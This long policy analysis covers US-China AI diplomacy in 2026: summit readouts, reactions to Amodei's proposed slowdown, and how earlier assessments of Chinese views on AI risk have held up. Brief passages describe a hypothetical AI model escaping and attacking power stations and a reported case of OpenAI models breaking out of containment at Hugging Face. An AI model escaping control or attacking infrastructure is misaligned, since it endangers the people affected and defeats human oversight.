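The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour. Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

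The Chinese account comes from the readout that Xinhua published. The American account is less formal because it comes mostly from what Trump and Bessent told journalists on 20 November.

| Subject | Chinese readout | Trump and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Xi asks both countries to ensure it "always" | Bessent mentions it for military decisions |
| Military decisions | Not mentioned | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans should "always" be involved |
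| Guardrails | Not mentioned | Trump: "some joint guardrails" |
| Super intelligence | Trump asks for more cooperation in it | Trump: "it may be too super" |
| Limits on chip sales | Not mentioned | Bessent: they will stay in place |

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report on the news aggregator BigGo Finance, uses a slightly different phrase and adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. If that is right, they may have meant different things by it.

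Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in two ways in the same CNBC interview. AsiaOne first quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require a person to approve each target that a system selects, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave the targets to AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

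### What the readouts can show

A commitment is most credible when both governments publish it in the same words. They did so for the 2024 nuclear statement, and also for the dialogue and the incident channel, apart from the name. The understanding on military decisions is less credible, because it rests on American statements and Beijing is not known to have confirmed it. Chinese officials may have thought that Xi's sentence on human control covered it, or they may have agreed to less than Bessent described.

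A government's readout is weaker evidence about the other side's leader than about its own. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi worries about AI, while Trump includes it in a list of areas for business that begins with farm products and energy. Chinese editors chose which of Trump's words to include, so this contrast gives less support to the popular claim than it seems to. They included his statement that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", which Beijing wanted to publicise, and they had an equally good reason to present Xi as the responsible one. Trump told reporters the next day that he had spoken of guardrails at the meeting, but if he did, the editors left it out.

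A government's published account of its own leader is more useful. Xi's advisers wanted the world to know that he had raised human control with Trump, as he had in his July keynote in Shanghai. This is evidence of stated concern, but it doesn't show whether he discussed the subject at length or only mentioned it. Similarly, the White House wanted credit in September for a channel and a new name, and in November Bessent counted the military understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip. An administration that thought AI risk was imaginary would probably not have advertised either agreement.

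China's descriptions of the dialogue also suggest that it has several purposes. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, but insisted on a central role for the United Nations. He called the dialogue part of building "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua. Geopolitechs interpreted China's approach in Geneva in a similar way. Xi's language about losing control became much stronger between 2024 and 2026, but his diplomats still seem to value AI talks partly for the sake of the relationship with the United States.

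### Ceremony and channels

Critics think the summits produced more ceremony than substance. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report, described the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, gave the critics some support when he said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills. The meeting that specialists discussed in ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) had launched the AI dialogue but left the rivalry over technology unresolved.

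The Shenzhen meeting is even easier to criticise. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two men hugged. They talked for an hour and also had to discuss trade, drugs, Taiwan and Iran, so they can't have spent long on AI.

The usual reply is that rivals need a way to talk before they can agree on anything difficult. Analysts told CBS News in September that the new working groups mattered because they could stop disputes from escalating. Speaking about farm trade, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, similarly told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something easy, show results and build trust. The Cold War provides some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear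 tests and nine years before they first limited their missiles.

An incident channel could also help after a loss of control. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese power stations, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered the attack. A quick, believable warning could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers shut the model out, though it would not prevent the escape.

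The reply is persuasive about crises, but only if each government answers when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a telephone link. A government that does not want to admit it has lost control of a model has even more reason to stay silent. As of early December, neither side was known to have said who would answer calls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

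## Concern compared with willingness to slow down

The talks described so far required neither government to give up much. A better test of how seriously leaders take a danger is whether they will give up speed, money or advantage to reduce it.

A government's willingness or refusal to slow down AI development doesn't prove how worried it is about losing control. A leader who fears losing control may still refuse to slow down, because a rival would carry on or because some other precaution seems good enough. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary might accept a slowdown because it would hurt the rival more.

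Both governments have held back their own companies over risks other than losing control of AI. China fined Alibaba, stopped Ant Group's share listing and still makes chatbots pass a political assessment before launch. In June 2026 Washington made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks, probably because it feared misuse or theft. But in September 2026 both governments had to say whether they would slow AI down because it might escape human control, and both said no within days of each other.

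### What Amodei proposed

Support for a slowdown had been growing in American companies all summer. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, recounts that in June and July Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require slowing development. Mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but Chinese officials did not respond.

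More alarming warnings followed on 8 September, when Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the Chinese state news site Guangming Online carried a fairly neutral *Global Times* report on the warnings. It said the researchers did not consider the threat imminent but thought the technology was advancing far faster than expected. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) provides an English translation of the *Global Times* report.

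On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to slow the development of new models and let independent evaluators in to check that they were. He also wanted the United States and China to eventually agree on a "speed limit". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), he told CBS that the two governments should at least agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

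*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop China from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them. He wanted action against smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argued that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, so the United States needed to protect that lead first.

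Slowing its own work would be a sacrifice for Anthropic, but the plan also involves keeping chips from China, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors far more than Anthropic.

Altman and Elon Musk supported a slowdown. Altman asked the American government to help coordinate one, and told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Puel (2026) reports in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI") that Altman also suspended OpenAI's plan to list its shares. If safety was the reason, he gave up more than either government offered to.

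The plan was also far from finished. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies would first have to agree on what to slow, which could be the abilities of new models, the computing power used to train them or the share of staff and chips that goes into building them. They would then need a way to check on each other, and methods for doing that are still at an early stage. The government would also have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors and impose the agreement on any company that refused to join. An official could reasonably have rejected the plan on these grounds alone, but the officials who did reject it talked mostly about the rivalry between the two countries.

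### How Beijing answered

The main official response came on 14 September from foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI well, and that all parties should develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. The *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) gives the statement at length.

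Guo may have meant that fears about AI were exaggerated, as many foreign reports concluded, but Amodei's essay expressed fears of both AI and China, and Guo did not say which he meant. The *Global Times* seems to have had the fear of China in mind. Late that evening it published an article by Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which said that declaring a winner in AI would clearly not make the shared risks any less real. So on the day of the foreign ministry's statement, a Party newspaper was treating the risks as real and using them as an argument against racing.

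The commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". The ministry handles disputes over American chip controls, so it had an obvious reason to respond to that part of the plan. Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

The *Global Times* ranks well below either ministry, but it gave the fullest explanation. It wrote that the essay looked like a "voice of reason" on safety but was really a "Cold War script" for containing China. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, editors there and at *China Daily* followed with editorials arguing that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back with export controls, then use the American lead to set global safety rules without China. The editors also accused American companies of smearing China to justify runaway spending and to win regulations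 that would keep out smaller American competitors.

The American president personally answered Amodei. Xi Jinping is not known to have done so, and the Chinese response came from spokespeople and newspapers.

### Chen Yixin's essay

Foreign reports often cited a fourth Chinese text, an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. It appeared in the internet regulator's journal on 13 September, a day after Amodei's. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presented the two events together, which makes it look as if Beijing was warning about AI and rejecting a slowdown at the same time.

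Chen Yixin's 2026 essay looks like a regular contribution for the regulator's annual cybersecurity week and was probably not a reply to Amodei. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reported that he had written for the same journal a year earlier, at almost the same point in September. In that article, he accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber industry and called this the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. In another earlier article for the journal, he warned of cyberattacks, data leaks and "cognitive warfare" driven by AI, according to *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* (Liu).

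The essay's six risks also fall outside the debate about losing control of AI. According to Martin, the essay puts threats to political security first and also covers automated hacking, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms to govern society, and warfare. On hacking, Chen Yixin writes that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in large numbers and link them into complete attacks, which endangers China's critical infrastructure. He names two American models as signs of this but treats them as tools that people might use, not as systems that might escape.

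The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen Yixin's essay doesn't mention human extinction. The essay complains about export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", meaning models that companies such as Anthropic keep to themselves. It is therefore good evidence that China's security ministry takes AI seriously, and some evidence that loss of control is not the ministry's main worry.

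The Cyberspace Administration gave a different impression the next day, 14 September, when it released a new version of its AI safety framework at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. The new version focuses on autonomous agents and robots and, according to Martin, identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, and earlier versions also used that phrase for accidents and misuse. But if officials thought foreigners had invented the danger, they would hardly have called it a core risk on the same day that the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. They must have drafted the text well before Amodei's essay, so it wasn't a response to him.

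### How Washington answered

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown more bluntly than any Chinese official. On 13 September he told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He then phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress, and called fears that AI would "take over" a "hoax". That month he also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to SCSP.

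House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States could not pause AI development without losing its edge to China. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves, although the heads of several of them had just asked for the government's help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

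The table separates two things that are easy to confuse: whether each official or newspaper denied the danger, and why they opposed the plan.

| Who answered | Denied that AI could escape control? | Main objection to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Yes | The United States would lose its lead |
| Johnson | Not in his reported remarks | The United States would lose its lead |
| Bessent | Not in his reported remarks | The United States must stay ahead of China |
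| Chinese foreign ministry | Unclear, since "fear-mongering" has two possible meanings | Fear and confrontation hamper global governance |
| Chinese commerce ministry | Not in its reported remarks | The United States wants technological dominance |
| *Global Times* | No, it called the risks shared | The plan would contain China |
| Chen Yixin | No, but he wrote about other dangers | None known |

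Trump is the only one of them who plainly dismissed the danger, though two months later he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His dismissal is modest evidence that Chinese leaders take loss of control more seriously, but it is not evidence that they would do more about it.

The two governments also objected to the plan for opposite reasons. Trump said a slowdown would help China, and Chinese officials said it would preserve the American lead. Trump's objection applies if American companies slow down alone, because China would then catch up. The Chinese objection applies if both countries slow down and the United States also cuts off China's chips, because the American lead would then last.

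### Why China refused

Some observers think that Chinese officials don't believe AI could escape their control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", enormously useful and manageable through regulation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*).

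Someone who trusts regulation can still think that a runaway model is possible, but believe that the Chinese state could stop it. This would explain why officials can list loss of control as a core risk and see no need to slow down. Their confidence may be misplaced, because a blackout in China would not stop copies of a model running on servers abroad. Tse also thought that recent incidents had acted as "warning shots" and moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities. The *Qiushi* essay on human survival, two months later, is another reason to doubt that officials see no need to slow down only because they don't believe in the risk.

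Others think Beijing was rejecting the chip controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China feared "security" might become a tool for restricting its technological development. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the *Global Times*, thought Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while wanting to begin by restricting China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The suspicion extends beyond people quoted in state media. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the essay "self-serving editorializing" that appeared just as Chinese models were catching up.

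The timing gives this explanation some support. Chinese officials did not respond in June or July, when Altman and more than 1,000 employees raised the idea of slowing down. They responded only when Amodei combined it with demands for tighter controls on China. But his essay was more prominent than the earlier statements and appeared less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, so officials would have had more reason to answer it whatever it said about chips.

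A third explanation is that China refused because it is behind. A country in that position has little to gain from an agreement that slows everyone, since the leader would stay in front. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times* that a company struggling to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". George Chen of The Asia Group said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers a theory that also fits the refusal, which is that Chinese leaders loosen control over companies when they feel weak.

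If Beijing cared only about catching up, however, it should have welcomed one part of the plan, an American slowdown, which would help China whether or not China joined it. Chinese officials could have praised Amodei for restraining his own company and ignored the rest. Perhaps they gave no such praise because they didn't expect a slowdown to happen. Ma thought no company would really slow down, and each wanted the others to stop while it kept going.

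A proposal to slow down without chip controls would help test these explanations. If Beijing was objecting to the controls, it should be much more open to such a proposal. If it was mainly trying to catch up, or was confident that it could manage AI through regulation, it should still refuse.

The nearest thing to a test so far came on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he opposed restrictions that hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy instead. Gao was objecting to slowing down itself, so his objection would apply equally to a plan that placed no limits on China's chips.

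Gao is only one adviser, and he was still responding to calls from OpenAI and Anthropic. But his remarks suggest that suspicion of Amodei influenced the tone of Beijing's answer more than the decision to refuse. Chinese leaders would probably have turned down a politer proposal too, but with less talk of the Cold War.

### Scepticism among Chinese experts

Sheehan and Zhuang's study, published on 19 November, is the most careful attempt to find out what people outside the government thought. Sheehan and Zhuang wanted to test a common conclusion from September, that China had rejected all cooperation on safety. They used official statements, state newspapers, China's technology and business media, and conversations with members of its AI policy community.

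Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that much of the Chinese technical and policy community is sceptical of a slowdown but has not rejected it. Some sceptics doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that the plan could work. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about the risks of the most advanced AI and an interest in slowing down as one possible response, but the wider community is not embracing the idea. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that much of the coverage in Chinese technology and business media was factual, and described American executives' positions and how the different camps disagreed.

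They argue that the official reaction was mainly an answer to what Amodei said about China. In their view, when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will always respond to the attack. This convincingly explains the editorials, which contained little about whether slowing down would make AI safer. It's also a convenient explanation for anyone who hopes for a deal, because it means Beijing has not yet really answered the question.

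Sheehan and Zhuang see the same kind of scepticism in the United States, and the September dispute offers many examples. Americans who doubt that a slowdown could work usually point to China. Thompson says he often hears that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, that it can't unless China does too, and that China won't. Chinese sceptics such as Ma similarly predict that American companies won't slow down. Both groups expect the other country to cheat, so they see little point in their own country going first.

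Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides might prefer that nobody raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Sheehan told Thompson that the dilemma is real, but he doubted that the first country to build superintelligence would gain the permanent dominance Bessent fears. If Sheehan is right about that, slowing down would be less dangerous for either country than its officials assume.

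Nobody can check the private conversations the study draws on, and Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank may be more interested in safety than their colleagues. Sheehan and Zhuang also don't count how many people hold each view. But other observers describe a similar difference between private and public opinion. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that Chinese safety researchers are very concerned about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that their discussions are very sophisticated. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that the two countries' concerns are more alike than different, but that people in China don't argue about them in public.

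On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a Chinese engineer at DeepSeek, published a blog post about feeling trapped in the AI race, and it spread widely. He expected AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. If he stopped working on it, he wrote, other companies would build the same systems anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu feared losing his work and a future in which a few companies, above all Anthropic, control the best AI. He was not writing about AI that nobody controls, but like Johnson, he reasoned that slowing down is pointless if others carry on.

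The difference between scepticism and rejection matters most if the sceptics could be persuaded. Better verification methods would answer some doubts about feasibility. Scott Singer thinks China's position may well change as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. He made that prediction on 15 September, before Qing Yuan's essay and Gao's speech, which point in different directions.

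### What each refusal would have cost

On 14 September the Atlantic Council advised readers not to count on Trump and Xi to slow AI down, but not to rule it out either. The first part of that advice proved right ten days later, when their summit produced a dialogue and a warning channel but no slowdown. The second part was so cautious that no outcome could disprove it. Triolo, who was more specific, thought that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of the most advanced models, but that an agreement was a long way off because the two governments had not settled basic points, such as which models to test and how.

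A government that is somewhat worried about the risks of AI, but unwilling to give up much to reduce them, will agree to talks and refuse a slowdown. So the two governments' agreement to discuss the risks is mostly consistent with an American president siding with Beijing against restraint, although SCSP found the combination paradoxical.

Washington's refusal is stronger evidence of unwillingness to slow down than Beijing's, because Amodei offered the two governments very different terms. He asked China to accept fewer chips now and a limit on the pace of AI development later. Almost any government would have refused those terms, however frightened it was of AI. He offered Washington a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead, with restrictions on China from the start, and the administration still turned down the slowdown. In November it tightened the chip restrictions again.

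American officials can reasonably point out that their companies would have had to slow down first, with no assurance that China would follow. Amodei called that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. Chinese leaders haven't yet faced an equally attractive offer. Neither government is known to have proposed a slowdown that would bind both countries equally without involving the chip controls.

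## How judgments made between 2017 and 2024 have held up

Foreign observers have been judging China's attitude to AI risk since 2017, and most of their judgments are now old enough to check. Few observers made explicit forecasts, so checking a judgment usually means asking what it would reasonably have led a reader at the time to expect. On that test, people who expected Chinese scientists and officials to start voicing worries about AI did well, as did people who expected Beijing to put growth first.

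### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goal was for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. Many foreign readers took this as a plan for dominance. Graham Allison of Harvard's Belfer Center co-wrote an essay meant to "sound an alarm" about the prospect of China overtaking the United States in applying AI within a decade.

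The plan contains more about risk than this reading suggests. The State Council warns that AI may disrupt employment, privacy, the law and international relations, and tells officials to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). It set 2025 as the date for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, along with "AI security assessment and control capabilities". It also called for an early warning system and for supervision of algorithms from design to use.

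Very little of this concerns loss of control. In the passage on supervision, the State Council tells officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The closest it comes to discussing loss of control is a promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries. It does not explain the phrase, which may mean robots turning against their makers.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) includes the translators' readings of the plan alongside its text, and they disagreed about what mattered most. Elsa Kania stressed competition and military uses, and thought China might surpass the United States. Rogier Creemers thought the drafters were mainly trying to solve problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population, and that it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. He compared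 it to a list for Santa, with some phrases included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster called its attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

The dominance reading was right about China's ambition. It is still unclear whether China will achieve it by 2030, though in August 2026 Chinese experts put their country's models about six months behind. But anyone who concluded from the plan that Beijing would leave AI unregulated was wrong. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023 and on chatbots in August 2023, well before the 2025 target. Triolo and Webster had therefore noticed something important, but they could not have known from the plan that the rules would mostly be about political content, or that the internet regulator would write them instead of the science ministry, which had driven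 the plan.

### Jeffrey Ding and Gregory Allen

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed four myths about Chinese AI. One was the belief, common at the time, that people in China hardly discussed AI safety. But the report also gave a good deal of evidence for that belief. More than 150 people attended a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California, and only one of them worked at a Chinese institution. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong.

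These figures measure contact with Western organisations better than they measure worry, and Ding used them to measure contact. For evidence of worry, he looked at Chinese texts. A 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government think tank had a chapter on the Asilomar principles and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At a seminar to launch the book, the head of a law institute wanted scholars to deal with AI's problems early, while the dean of Tsinghua's law school thought people should embrace AI and not worry too much. Ding concluded that a serious discussion was emerging and that it was too early to say where it would lead.

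Ding soon found more of it in a long essay on the risks of superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding translated the essay in *The Bostrom of China*, an issue of his newsletter. Although he translated Chinese writing on AI every week, he had never heard of Zhao before.

Ding's main judgment has held up well, partly because it was modest. He also suggested, more boldly, that AI might be the first technology in which China succeeded in setting international standards. The word "might" makes that hard to judge, but the signs so far are poor. In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote that China's past attempts to set up organisations for governing technology had not been particularly successful, although developing countries might find its new World AI Cooperation Organization more attractive.

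Gregory Allen wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He drew on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, during which he met diplomats, heads of military AI laboratories, scholars and executives. He judged that Chinese officials had begun to worry about an AI arms race, but that most of the leadership was pursuing military AI aggressively anyway.

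The evidence for worry included a July 2018 speech by Fu Ying, the former vice minister who later presented CnAISDA in Paris. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the threat AI posed "to mankind". One official told Allen privately that states might attack more readily if machines did the fighting. A senior scholar at a military think tank supported something like arms control for AI, but thought it would be very hard to monitor.

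For the other judgment, Allen cited Zeng Yi, a defence executive (not the scientist of the same name), who expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. He also cited China's April 2018 position paper at the United Nations, which supported a ban on such weapons but defined them so narrowly that a ban would have affected almost nothing. Allen considered this the strongest sign that China might be insincere. He added that countries often lament an arms race while taking part in it.

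Press coverage reported the worry but left out some of the rest. The Verge's headline was *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019).

Later events fit both of Allen's judgments. Ding Xuexiang warned of "disorderly competition" in 2025, but China had been slow to accept even the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, the officials Allen met feared war between states rather than AI escaping its operators, so his report is good evidence about military escalation but provides little evidence about loss of control.

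### Drexel and Kelley's warning

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, made the strongest case against Beijing. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS argued that AI could produce a disaster in China similar to the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. People feared a nuclear exchange during the Cold War, they wrote, but the worst nuclear disaster came from a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government that handled the crisis badly.

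Drexel and Kelley explained their reasons more fully that summer in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. About four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans. They blamed this optimism on a loose safety culture and on "disaster amnesia", in which the state hides its failures so that nobody learns from them. They cited He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos, and the early handling of COVID-19. Authorities had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about COVID-19, the 2002 SARS outbreak and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s.

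Kelley said relatively few people in China were warning about AI and their influence was unclear. Drexel thought the Chinese writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral". Kelley wondered about China's support for international standards, asking, "Is it all for show?" She didn't expect the public mood in China to become more negative "anytime soon".

The past accidents are good evidence of how Chinese authorities treat whistleblowers and bad news, but weaker evidence of whether leaders fear a disaster beforehand. A government that has lived through SARS and COVID-19 might be quicker to add AI to its list of possible emergencies, and China's added it in early 2025.

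The claim about peripheral voices was already doubtful when Drexel made it. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo at its first study session on AI in October 2018, co-wrote the 2021 paper warning that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Two months after the interview, Xi used his Global AI Governance Initiative to call for AI to remain "under human control". In November 2023, China signed the declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park.

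Drexel returned to the larger claim a year later in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written with Caleb Withers. The paper refers to the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". A catastrophe here is an event too large for even the highest level of government to manage at first. Drexel and Withers gave three reasons: Beijing's hurry to develop AI, its record in past crises and its censorship of news about accidents.

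No known AI accident in China fits that definition so far. But the claim has no date or probability attached, so it would be hard to call it wrong even in 2035. The claim is also that China will hide its accidents, so a lack of reports is weak evidence against it. DeepSeek's reported decision not to publish its tests for extreme risks gives some support to the point about secrecy. However, the best-documented case of AI breaking out of containment, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models.

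Other specialists were sceptical of Chinese concern for a different reason. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers), a pair of commentaries that CSIS published after ChatGPT's release, examined four newly translated Chinese texts and found worry about politically undesirable content, threats to the regime and falling behind the United States. Neither commentary reported any concern about AI escaping control. Their reading was a good guide to the binding rules China has written since, but not to what Xi would say in 2026.

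### Two assessments from August 2024

The present debate began with two articles in August 2024. *The Economist* reported that China's elite was divided over the dangers of AI and that Xi might side with those who were worried. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that there was "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about catastrophic risk.

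Sheehan described a concern that began among scientists around 2020 and then moved towards the leadership. The science ministry's expert committee called for human control in 2021, after Gao's paper. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The head of Zhipu signed a statement on "redlines" for AI in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

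Sheehan's most important evidence was a single clause on overseeing AI *anquan* in the plenum decision of July 2024. The clause appeared in a passage on disaster relief and emergency response, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the Party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the clause referred to large threats to public safety, not censorship. The 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI *anquan* among national emergencies, gives this reading some support.

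Sheehan acknowledged the limits of his evidence. An official explainer on the plenum mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but no risk specific to the most advanced models, although an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". He noted that China might have signed the Bletchley declaration only to keep its seat in international talks. He also thought that Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and that binding agreements were unlikely.

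In an interview three weeks later, Sheehan said "we don't really know" when asked what the Party's top leaders understood about AI (*How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville, 2024).

Unlike most of the others, Sheehan named developments to watch. One was whether regulators would require developers to run the safety tests that Chinese laboratories had designed. No published national rule requires such tests for loss of control. Another was whether China would create something like the British and American safety institutes. It launched CnAISDA six months later. But Sheehan had written that the powers of any such body would show how much the government cared about it, and Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no separate staff or budget. In the interview, Sheehan also guessed that the text of a national AI law was at least two years away. In August 2026, almost two years later, a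 Chinese official was still describing research into such a law.

His central claim therefore holds for what Chinese leaders say, but much less for rules. Their statements changed a great deal in the two years after his article, eventually including Xi's use of "loss of control" and the *Qiushi* essay on human survival.

*The Economist* was right that the elite was divided. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao pressed for more work on safety while Gao called AGI a distant possibility, and two years later Party journals were still printing opposite views. The suggestion that Xi might side with those who were worried is harder to judge, because it is compatible with almost anything he could have done. He has since adopted their language, but he has not rejected any of the growth targets they might want to limit.

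The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion*, from an Australian think tank, said that Xi wanted AI to develop fast but that the Party's tendency to overregulate could hinder this.

### The record so far

The verdicts apply to what each judgment led people to expect, not to the quality of the research behind it.

| Date | Judgment | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
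|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Common reading of the plan: China seeks dominance and will neglect risk | The ambition was real, but binding rules followed within five years | Partly borne out |
| 2017 | Triolo and Webster, in Creemers and colleagues: the plan shows foresight about law and ethics | Rules came early but mostly covered content | Partly borne out |
| 2018 | Jeffrey Ding: a serious discussion of AI safety is emerging in China | Senior scientists, and later Xi, spoke about losing control of AI | Borne out |
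| 2018 | Jeffrey Ding: China may become the standard-setter in AI | Little success so far | Untestable as stated |
| 2019 | Allen, for CNAS: officials fear an AI arms race but pursue military AI | Warnings about competition continued, as did reluctance to accept limits | Borne out |
| 2023 | Drexel and Kelley, in Joe Webster's interview: Chinese warnings are few and peripheral, and the mood will not change soon | Xi endorsed human control of AI within months | Wrong about the elite |
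| 2023–2024 | Drexel and colleagues, for CNAS: an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China | None known | Untestable as stated |
| After ChatGPT | Arcesati and Creemers: Beijing's main worries are content, regime security and falling behind | Fits the binding rules, but not Xi's statements of 2026 | Partly borne out |
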